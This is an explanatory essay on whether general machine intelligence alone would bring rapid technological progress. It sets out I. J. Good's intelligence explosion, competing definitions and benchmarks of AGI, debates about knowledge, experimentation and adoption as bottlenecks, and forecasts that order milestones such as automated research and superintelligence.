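# Whether general machine intelligence alone would drive transformative technological progress

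## The claim that general intelligence would be enough

General machine intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, mainly over whether intelligence includes a store of knowledge. Many forecasts about AI assume that once machines are generally intelligent, rapid progress in every other technology will follow.

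The statistician I. J. Good first stated that assumption clearly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper describes an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means a rapid acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve their successors. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

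Taken strictly, that reasoning covers only how machines could build more intelligent machines. The phrase "last invention" implies that they would also advance medicine, energy and other fields, but the passage hardly argues for this. Good had been more open about this step earlier. In a 1959 report that Stafforini quotes, he expected people to hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how this would happen. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more money a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. An "explosive development in science" would follow, by which he meant progress far faster than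 science had ever made. His guess for the date was 1978.

Philosophers have taken up different parts of the argument. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats it as an argument about ever-greater levels of intelligence. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explicitly makes the wider claim. He expects superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best people or large groups of experts across most domains, to speed up progress in all other fields. He thinks it would probably quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee. His examples include molecular manufacturing, self-reproducing space probes and an end to ageing and disease. A reader can accept the intelligence explosion that Chalmers describes and still doubt that it would lead to these advances.

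Written out, the wider claim has four premises and a conclusion. The wording is a reconstruction, and no single author puts it exactly so.

1. A machine can match human intelligence in general.
2. People, or the machine itself, can copy it, speed it up and improve it.
3. Intelligence is the main limit on technological progress.
4. Whatever else progress needs, such a machine can obtain quickly.
5. So transformative progress follows soon.

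People do dispute the first two, copying and improvement. Bostrom points out that, "hardware aside", a second copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing once the first exists, but the hardware is a real expense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists four pathways by which AI could keep advancing after AGI, including AI systems that automate AI research, but leaves open how fast they would proceed and what might obstruct them. François Chollet, a researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, doubts that there is unlimited room above the human level. According to the blog Noahpinion, he sees intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so that beyond some point improving it is like rounding off a ball that is already nearly round.

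Even if a machine arrives that is cleverer than any living scientist and runs in a million copies, whether new medicines and power stations follow depends on premises 3 and 4, and most of the dispute is about them. The two premises are also linked. If a lack of intelligence were the only thing holding technology back, the machine would not need to obtain anything else, and premise 4 would be unnecessary. The more technology is held back by a lack of other things, the more the conclusion depends on the machine's ability to obtain them. The progress that the conclusion says will come "soon" cannot come before the machine has obtained them, which premise 4 says it will do "quickly".

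Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes close to asserting both. He writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy "have been the fundamental limiters on human progress", and that with plenty of each, plus good governance, people could in theory have anything else. His claim therefore requires energy and good governance as well as intelligence. He looks to robots for the rest. In this concrete version of premise 4, people would first have to build a million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way. Those robots would then dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that turn out more robots, chip plants and data centres.

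Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, rejects both. In a column that News India Times reprinted in September 2026, he describes "intelligence is all you need" as the unspoken assumption behind Altman's hopes and the matching fears. A cure for cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. He allows that more intelligence might raise the share of experiments that succeed, but says it would not eliminate the wait. Greater intelligence also cannot substitute for a power grid or a supply chain, or build one overnight.

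The doubt is about as old as the claim. An editor of the book containing Good's 1962 essay added a bracketed paragraph to the end of the essay, saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example was psychical research. This is a poor example, because a simpler explanation for the lack of progress is that psychic phenomena do not exist, but the general point does not depend on it.

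Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is harder to place because he forecasts rapid progress but also framed the question that sceptics now put to him. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his proposal that people think about "the marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds while everything else stays the same, and work out which other factors become the limit when intelligence is very high. He answered that those factors would limit intelligence heavily at first, but that it would find more and more ways around them. The economist Benjamin Jones opened a 2026 conference paper on AI with Amodei's question.

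### What "alone" could mean

Whether general intelligence alone would bring transformative progress depends on what "alone" excludes, and people on opposite sides often take it to exclude different things.

"Alone" might mean without further knowledge, so that the machine thinks very well but has only what it already knows to work with. Accumulated knowledge is what a population has found out and passed on in writing, tools, institutions and skills. Some of it is tacit, which means that people learn it through practice or contact and have never fully put it into words. I. J. Good's machine is educated before it designs anything, so he did not assume that it could do without such knowledge. The editor of his essay suspected that this education would leave gaps, and that human scientists might keep an advantage through clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language".

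In another version of the claim, the machine has every library on Earth but no new experiments or observations, so it can only reason from what people already know. How far that would take it varies greatly by field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes one of the bolder forecasts, a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade, but even there the speed-up is uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology gain most because reasoning or simulation can advance them, while particle physics and drug development gain less because their experiments are slow or expensive.

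On another reading, the machine can run experiments freely, but only with existing physical capital, the economists' term for durable equipment such as laboratories, power stations and factories. Mukunda uses the atomic bomb as an example. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced the uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Those shares show that the physicists could not have made a bomb by themselves, but not what was delaying the project at any given moment, because a cheap input can hold up all the others.

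Finally, "alone" might exclude wide adoption. Diffusion, the spread of an invention into general use, is separate from invention, and a cure that works in one hospital has not yet changed the health of a country. Vinge (1993) evidently had this gap in mind when he wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that without superhuman minds the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Although he believed in the singularity, he did not assume that a society can absorb whatever it invents.

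Hardly anyone defends the claim with all four exclusions in force. For example, Good thinks the machine would also need a school, and Altman thinks it would need energy and robots. People who say that intelligence would be enough usually mean that it would quickly bring about the other things, so many arguments that seem to be about the power of thought are really about how soon those things would arrive.

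### Sufficient, necessary and limiting

A bakery with one baker and one oven shows the difference between a necessary condition, a sufficient condition and a limiting factor. The oven is necessary because the bakery can't make bread without it. It is not sufficient, meaning enough to guarantee bread, because the bakery also needs a baker, flour and heat. Together, the four are sufficient. To decide what to spend money on, the owner also needs to know the limiting factor, the one whose shortage sets the pace of production. If shaped loaves pile up because the oven is full, the oven is the limiting factor, and a second baker would increase output very little. If she buys another oven, the baker may become the limiting factor instead.

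Deliberate invention requires intelligence. Intelligence could also be the limiting factor today and still not be enough on its own. In that case, a large new supply of it would speed up progress until something else ran short, and after that, more intelligence would add little. Premise 3 would then be true today but false after AGI, which is one reason why evidence about what limits research now does not settle whether intelligence would be enough.

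The baker and the oven are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is plentiful and neither can fully replace the other. A clever baker may get twice the bread from one oven by inventing a flatter loaf that bakes in half the time, but will still need the oven. People who accept premise 4 expect machine intelligence to find many ways to get more from existing equipment, and also to build more equipment. People who reject it think the efficiency gains will run out and the new equipment will take years to build.

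Suppose the flatter loaf sells, and the same baker with the same oven now produces more bread in a day. Economists would record the gain as a rise in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. This is their usual proxy for technology because nobody can count ideas directly. It is a rough proxy, since it also includes gains from better management and leaves out an invention until somebody uses it. Measuring progress this way therefore means counting adoption as part of progress.

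Research effort is the number of researchers, human or machine, adjusted for their speed and ability. Research productivity is the rate of progress per unit of that effort. A million copies of a brilliant machine would greatly increase research effort. But if the remaining problems are harder than the ones already solved, research productivity would fall, and progress would speed up only if effort rose faster than productivity fell.

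### One breakthrough and a change of pace

Mukunda opens his column with OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If the result holds, it is a breakthrough. But it is a single event, and aircraft, drugs and batteries could improve no faster next year than they did last year.

Transformative progress is a lasting rise in the pace of technological change, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* identifies at least one earlier change of that kind, the move to farming. During roughly 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every 230,000 years. Growth in the farming era was slow by industrial standards but extremely fast compared with what came before. The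 faster pace became normal after both the move to farming and the Industrial Revolution.

A temporary burst of progress can look just like a lasting change while it is happening. An AGI might spend five years rapidly solving problems for which the data already exist, after which progress would fall back to its old rate for lack of new data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper that models progress in AI software, defines a "software intelligence explosion" in a way that excludes such a burst. The definition requires the growth rate itself to keep rising as the technology improves, which also rules out growth that settles at a constant rate, however high.

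Unlike an intelligence explosion, transformative progress does not require continued acceleration, since a pace that rose tenfold and then held steady would qualify. But it does require faster progress in technology at large, whereas an explosion in the paper's sense could take place in AI software while every other technology moved at its usual speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does forecast faster progress in technology at large, but it describes a century of development within a single decade, which leaves open whether the following decade would keep up that pace.

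## Whether knowledge and reasoning are part of general intelligence

The definition of general intelligence partly determines whether a generally intelligent machine would already know what it needs to invent things. A forecaster who includes knowledge in the definition of AGI does not have to explain how AGI would acquire it.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Discussions of this question usually start with the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between two kinds of human intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes fluid intelligence as a general, flexible and innate ability to deal with problems, and crystallised intelligence as the knowledge and abilities a person has acquired over time. An adolescent may have about as much fluid intelligence as an adult, but usually has less crystallised intelligence because she has had less time to acquire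 it.

Some tests measure mainly fluid intelligence or mainly knowledge. In Raven's progressive matrices, the test-taker chooses the shape that continues a short sequence of simple shapes, which depends very little on schooling. A vocabulary test mostly measures what a person has learned. Reasoning is largely a fluid ability, but it needs knowledge to work with. Someone who excels at Raven's matrices but has never learned calculus cannot use it to plot a rocket's path, although she might invent it given enough years.

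In people, skill is a fair sign of the ability to learn. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it and could probably have learned many other things. A chess program may have no ability to learn. Its programmers did the learning, and the program can only play chess.

### What each definition counts

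After collecting some 70 definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Their formal version is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure is purely theoretical and that nobody can apply it directly to a real agent.

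Knowledge has no separate term in that formula, so it counts only if it helps the agent collect reward. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent, and answer that knowledge is not enough unless something can use it. They also argue that an agent that solves a hard problem immediately shows experience rather than intelligence, while one that solves it eventually may only have tried a vast number of answers. They care about how quickly an agent adapts and learns.

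Chollet goes further and controls for knowledge when measuring intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it started with, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two systems start with similar knowledge and spend the same time practising unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Without these controls, he says, developers can give a system almost any level of skill by using enough training data.

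His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles that assume only what he thinks people are born with. In his view, people innately expect objects to persist and to move as wholes, recognise that some things pursue goals, and have a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. He excludes language and even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

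OpenAI's 2018 charter takes the opposite approach and defines AGI only by its output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must have whatever knowledge and reasoning the work requires, but the definition doesn't depend on how it acquired them.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that separates knowledge from reasoning most explicitly. A machine counts as AGI once its thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that developed partly from Cattell's distinction. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points out of 100. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

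| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These figures show that knowledge and reasoning can develop largely separately. GPT-4 scored only one point lower than its successor for general knowledge, but it scored zero for reasoning about new problems, where its successor scored seven.

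General knowledge here means what most well-educated people have come across, such as the Congress of Vienna or the shape of a simple molecule. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out economically valuable specialised know-how, along with motor skills and touch. A system could therefore score 100 and still lack the knowledge to run a chip plant. A model trained on most of the internet has far more knowledge than the test covers, but the extra knowledge doesn't raise its score.

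Adding the ten scores together is open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, whereas a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores' product) is zero if any score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the results of a range of such rules, from lenient to strict, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, its total in the first version of the scores, to about 24%.

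No newer official scores seem to exist. In August 2026, the definition's own website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was by then a year old. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott put the chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Khoja, who helped write the definition, has since said that newer models make him more confident in the estimate. Since memory storage is worth 10 points, a model could not reach 95 without earning at least half of them.

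Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose their own list of ten faculties to test against human performance, including learning, memory and reasoning. The list therefore covers the ability to acquire and retain knowledge, which a one-off quiz would not measure.

### How the definition changes the claim

OpenAI's definition requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which includes research and engineering, so much of the claim that AGI would transform technology is true by definition. Such a machine would probably already have the knowledge to do research, and if its makers could run many copies cheaply, technological progress would very likely speed up. The main uncertainty is then when such a machine will exist, because its makers would first have to solve most of the problems that a sceptic might otherwise expect to limit its effect on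 technology.

Even so, the definition covers only "most" work, which might not include the laboratory work that limits progress in a given field. Outperforming biologists also would not remove the wait for living systems that Mukunda describes.

Under Chollet's definition, a system could count as generally intelligent while knowing almost nothing beyond a basic sense of objects, goals, small numbers and space, as long as it was remarkably good at learning. Such a system might arrive early, but it would have to learn a great deal before it could improve a battery. Anyone who claims that general intelligence alone would drive transformative progress would therefore have to explain how the system acquires that knowledge. A machine that can read could learn much of it very quickly, but tacit knowledge would take longer.

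A forecast of general intelligence applies only to the definition it was made for. The 2028 and 2030 dates refer to a machine with the abilities of a well-educated adult. Applying them to OpenAI's definition would produce a forecast that machines will outperform people across most of the economy by then, which Khoja and Hiscott did not make. They say that their definition may not match what the heads of AI companies have in mind.

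A definition of general intelligence can easily leave out autonomy in the same way. OpenAI's charter requires it, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. A machine that could answer any question a scientist asked would be very useful, but its effect on research would depend on how many good questions scientists could think of.

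### A gifted Roman and a well-read machine

A gifted engineer in ancient Rome might be as quick as any engineer alive today. Chollet's measure would rate the two as equally intelligent because it controls for what each was taught. Legg and Hutter would also consider the Roman highly intelligent, since they warn against classing people as unintelligent for having had limited access to education.

The test by Hendrycks and colleagues produces a more awkward result. Suppose that an examiner translates it into Latin and the Roman gets full marks on everything his schooling does not rule out. He keeps the 2 points for common sense but loses the 8 for science, social science, history and culture. In mathematics he keeps the points for arithmetic and geometry but loses the 6 for algebra, probability and calculus. On this rough and generous estimate he scores 86 out of 100, well ahead of GPT-5, even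 though he has never heard of microbes or electric currents.

An ancient Roman would not meet OpenAI's definition, because he would fail at nearly every office job in a modern city. He might do well in the economy of his own time, so whether he meets the definition depends partly on the date. No modern person would meet it either, because nobody can do most of the jobs in an economy. People cover those jobs only as a group, by specialising.

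The Roman's mind is as general as ours, but he could not come close to making a vaccine because that depends on the findings of many people who lived after him. Today's models start with recorded human knowledge, and no AI company is going to withhold it from them. The more relevant case is therefore a machine that has read everything but cannot learn from experience.

GPT-5 came close to that description. Its developers trained it and then froze it, which Khoja and Hiscott liken to amnesia because the model starts afresh with every session. Such a machine could still make discoveries by connecting two papers when no one person had read both. But if it suggested an experiment that failed in an interesting way, by the next session it would have lost whatever it learned from the failure, unless someone gave it the result again. A human researcher gets better at the work over months, partly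 in ways that she could not write down.

This hardly matters for a project that lasts an afternoon, because the model can keep the whole history in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that relying on the context window is not enough for tasks with weeks of accumulated context, and that it hides the missing ability instead of supplying it. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests other workarounds, including a notepad that the model rewrites at every step and software that extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant.

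Whether a model that keeps good notes has learned anything depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the system. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes capability as something that can reside in external memory and stored skills as well as in the model itself, and leaves open whether hand-tuned engineering of this kind already counts as learning. For technological progress, the boundary matters less than whether the system improves. If the notes let it do better in its tenth week than in its first, it has what research needs. People rely on notes too, although some skills, such as surgery, can't be learned from notes alone.

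GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, shows how much the software around a model can contribute. ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's test, puts a system into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software through which a model receives and acts on the game, and 99.9% with one that improved its memory. The consultancy Forrester, which considers Astra only just AGI, says it learns for itself within a single session. That is a real advance on a model that cannot adapt at all, but most research projects last much longer than a single session.

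Developers can also train a successor on what the frozen model found out. The series of models would then learn even if no single model did. How fast it learned would depend on how often developers trained a new model and how much of the earlier models' experience had been recorded.

### A few general abilities or a large library of skills

The economist Robin Hanson asks whether AGI would be a system that has learned many particular things or one that has learned a few key ways to learn. The answer affects whether a machine that becomes superb at mathematics and programming would also become good at everything else. Hanson remembers the question from 1984, when he first studied AI, and says it was one of the main points of disagreement in his debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

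Hanson compares two countries. The first trains its students only in mathematics and then assigns the best of them to learn its most important jobs. This might work quite well, because people who are good at mathematics tend to be good at learning other hard things. The second trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to earn its living by selling mathematical advice to the world. It stays poor, because there is little demand for the advice and mathematical skill helps too little in other trades.

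He bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, which runs the same large inherited set of skills faster and more reliably. If so, there is no small set of tricks for a machine to discover. Even if AI systems rapidly improved their own mathematics and programming, he thinks they would take decades to spread through the economy, because they could not learn most other jobs much faster than before.

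He points to how little AI has done for most other jobs. This is weak evidence, because even if the machines could learn anything, firms may have been slow to reorganise. He also mentions a common explanation for the faster gains in mathematics and programming, that answers there are easy to check. This is better evidence, because if performance depended mostly on a few general abilities, training on checkable problems ought to help a lot with uncheckable ones.

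On the opposing view, generality is a single property that a system either has or lacks. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI risk, compares it to Turing-completeness. Given enough time and memory, a computing system with a few simple features can carry out any computation that any other computer can, but a system missing just one of those features cannot. The essay argues that human thought has crossed a similar line, since people can form a model of any mathematical object, if necessary with pen and paper. A machine that crossed it could in principle master any science and write Hanson's library for itself.

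Chollet rejects the idea of a single threshold and compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can climb a mountain or swim across a lake, even though the human body evolved on the savanna, but she could not survive on Venus. Minds have similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points and much worse at finding the longest, although the two problems look nearly the same. A defender of the threshold could attribute this to limited memory and speed, and the essay does call such limits merely quantitative. But if a limit takes a thousand years to work around, it is still a serious obstacle for somebody who wants a new drug.

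The essay also concedes that humans with brains of modern size spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built a civilisation. Crossing the threshold was therefore not enough to produce fast progress, even if it was necessary. The essay predicts that a machine would go through this phase much more quickly, because developers would already have given it far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence needs.

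Its description of language models as having a great deal of crystallised intelligence and no fluid intelligence has held up less well, because it is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 7 points out of 10 for reasoning and Astra's results on unfamiliar games. These results do not settle Hanson's question, though, because learning the rules of a small game is very different from learning a trade. A better test would be to train a model heavily in mathematics and see whether it then needs much less practice to learn something unrelated, such as running a cell-culture laboratory.

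### Ability and invention among people

Studies of inventors offer some evidence on how much raw ability matters when people have roughly similar access to knowledge. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) linked Finnish income and patent records to army IQ tests given to conscripts. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even after adjusting for their parents' income and education. The pattern held among brothers close in age, which makes family background a less likely explanation. IQ also mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or a lawyer.

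Every man in that sample grew up in a modern country with schools, libraries and firms that wanted inventions. The study therefore shows that ability makes a difference when those things are present, but not what it would do without them. It also does not cover ability far outside the human range, which forecasts of superintelligence assume.

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications later in life and 4.5% more citations. Yet contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally high scorers from rich countries. If surroundings matter this much in mathematics, which needs almost no equipment, they probably matter at least as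 much in chemistry. An Olympiad score also reflects years of coaching, so it is not a clean measure of fluid intelligence.

Both studies compare individuals, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the total supply of talent rose. A higher scorer may have proved a theorem that somebody else would have proved a year later. In that case, her talent explains why she got the credit, but mathematics got the theorem only a year sooner.

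## How accounts of progress order the milestones

I. J. Good's argument puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, then the better machines it designs, then advances in everything else. Other accounts put many of the same milestones in a different order. The order matters because nothing that happens before AGI can be an effect of it. If machines could automate most research without being generally intelligent, AGI would not be the driver of technological progress, even if it arrived soon afterwards.

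Like Good, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts machine intelligence before other technological advances. Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes a biography in which he says that after AGI, people will mine asteroids, solve nuclear fusion and extract hydrogen fuel from seawater. He expects AGI in 2030, give or take a year, but thinks AI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs first, in areas such as memory and learning from experience.

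### Accelerating technology before machine intelligence

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technology was already accelerating before any machine could reason, and that machine intelligence is a product of this acceleration before it becomes a cause. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes a single process of acceleration that runs from the first living cells through brains and toolmaking to computers. Each stage produces something that speeds up the next, as when engineers use one generation of computers to design another. His earlier essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) forecast roughly 20,000 years of progress, at the 2001 rate, during the 21st century.

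Kurzweil expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 because he thought two other technologies would have matured by then. Cheap computers would supply the processing power, and detailed brain scans, eventually made by tiny robots inside the blood vessels, would show researchers how the brain works. These robots would therefore help produce machine intelligence, rather than result from it as they would in Good's order.

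His order assumes that exponential improvement continues whenever one technology reaches its limits and another replaces it. Computing fits this quite well. *From AGI to ASI*, by Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and AI contributed little to chip design for most of that time. But computing's record does not show that medicine or construction accelerated too.

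The slides for the economist Anton Korinek's Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (2026), also begin the rise of AI well before computers, with language about 300,000 years ago and then writing about 5,500 years ago. Both let people pass on knowledge. If AI belongs in that series, some of what people credit to machine intelligence comes from knowledge that people had accumulated over a very long time before it.

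### Automated research before a general agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could automate research before anyone builds a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes developers automating research and development, including AI development, one task at a time. One system might search for better designs, another might write code, and another might test the results. Each makes the next easier to build. The end point is what he calls comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that can together do any task people want done, including developing new services.

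The collection of services would be as capable as a general agent, but no single service would need to pursue its own goals across every field. People could still assemble a general agent from the services, but by then it would add much less.

This order depends on research dividing neatly into tasks that separate systems can do. Testing a thousand candidate materials can be split up this way, but deciding that a field has spent ten years on the wrong problem takes someone who understands the whole field. If much research requires that kind of understanding, Drexler's services would speed up supporting work without replacing the scientist, and a general agent would still have a lot to add.

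Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, treats the automation of science as the milestone. His *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) defines PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, and it might be bad at writing novels or comforting a child. Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid arguments about what counts as AGI, because he thinks something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

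Most of PASTA's effect on technological progress follows from its definition, as with AGI in OpenAI's charter. A forecaster who uses PASTA still has to show that one system, or a set of them, can do everything researchers do, including running a laboratory.

### From coding to research to industry

OpenAI has used two different sequences. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a five-level scale. Level 1 is chatbots, level 2 is reasoners that can solve problems as well as an educated person, and level 3 is agents that can act on a user's behalf. Level 4 is innovators that can help with invention, and level 5 is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at level 1 and thought it was close to level 2.

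The scale implies that a system has to be able to act before it can invent. This order makes sense for a chemist, who has to handle chemicals, but less sense for a mathematician. The scale also puts organisations last, which suggests that a group of machines could not do anything remarkable until each machine could invent on its own.

The later sequence covers only research. In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements. The intern does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and people still decide what it should work on. An automated researcher would carry out larger projects by itself. The two differ mostly in the length of their work and how much supervision they need, so the sequence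 rests on the assumption that a system that can do a few days of research can progress to doing a few months of it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario by a group of forecasters, runs through a similar sequence much faster. A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that AI methods would improve about 5 times as fast with the coder as with people working alone, 25 times as fast with the researcher and 2,000 times as fast with superintelligence. The industrial stage comes last, in 2028, when superintelligent systems direct the building of robot factories in special economic zones, where governments have waived the usual rules.

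Those multiples apply only to AI research. For industry, *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence can organise a build-out faster than people ever have. Its order of milestones therefore includes both disputed steps in the general claim. First, AI research has to speed up without running short of other inputs, such as computing power for experiments. Second, the resulting intelligence has to lead to physical production.

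*AI 2040*, a sequel, reverses the last two milestones. In its preferred plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, yet the economy takes off long before then. According to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, real output in the scenario grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The newsletter's author finds those numbers absurd, although he accepts that AGI and superintelligence could arrive fairly soon. The scenario still assumes that AI short of superintelligence is enough for explosive growth.

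### Parallel routes and separate thresholds

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, starts with AGI and describes four unordered paths from there to superintelligence: bigger models with more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. 一色 (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*, a summary for the Japanese trade press, stresses that these are not stages. All four could happen at once, and their effects might multiply.

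The argument rests mainly on a growth rate. Each year, hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms improves by a factor of about 3. The combined factor is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that rate, a developer that could run only 1,000 copies of the first AGI could run 100 million five years later, even if nobody improved the underlying model. This raises the question of whether 100 million copies working together would still count as merely human-level.

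Genewein has since written an essay on the same subject. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report on the essay, he thinks that more and faster agents might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, but that scaling alone does not guarantee every ability superintelligence would need.

Part of the argument is that widespread effects on science could come before AGI, or without it. Even if spending stopped growing and AI models stopped getting more capable, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given task by a factor of at least 4 each year, or about a million over a decade. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would then cost just under $1,000. Genewein and colleagues call this result "cognitive industrialization" and point out that almost anyone could then afford to do with today's AI what now takes a large budget.

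They also doubt that AGI would cause a single leap, and suggest that progress may instead come as a series of transformative changes across science and technology. With low confidence, they think the most likely outcomes are that AI stalls before AGI or moves fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence, though they do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Progress would stop exactly at human level only if several of the obstacles they list were hard limits. One possible obstacle is that a system has to test new concepts against the physical world before it can rely on them. If that is a hard limit, how fast intelligence grows depends on how fast experiments can be done, and experiments come before superintelligence in the order of milestones.

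*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) replaces the single milestone with two thresholds. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, summarised the argument in a November 2026 post. He calls one threshold competence, meaning skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics, and the other coordination, meaning how well agents work together. AI could become "supercompetent" or "supercooperative" separately, and he reserves "superintelligence" for AI that is both.

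Coordination matters because the difficulty of managing many people limits how large firms can grow. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because it is often cheaper to organise work inside a firm than to buy each piece of it on the market. As a firm grows, though, managing it gets harder, and at some size the advantage disappears. Imas calls this limit the "Coasian ceiling". If AI agents could coordinate in far larger groups than people can, firms could grow past it, and the economy would look very different even if no single agent had become cleverer.

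According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), gains in competence would gradually change wages, prices and who does which tasks, without much change to the structure of industries, while crossing the coordination threshold could abruptly change employment, wages and market concentration. Imas expects wages to be affected before employment or market structure.

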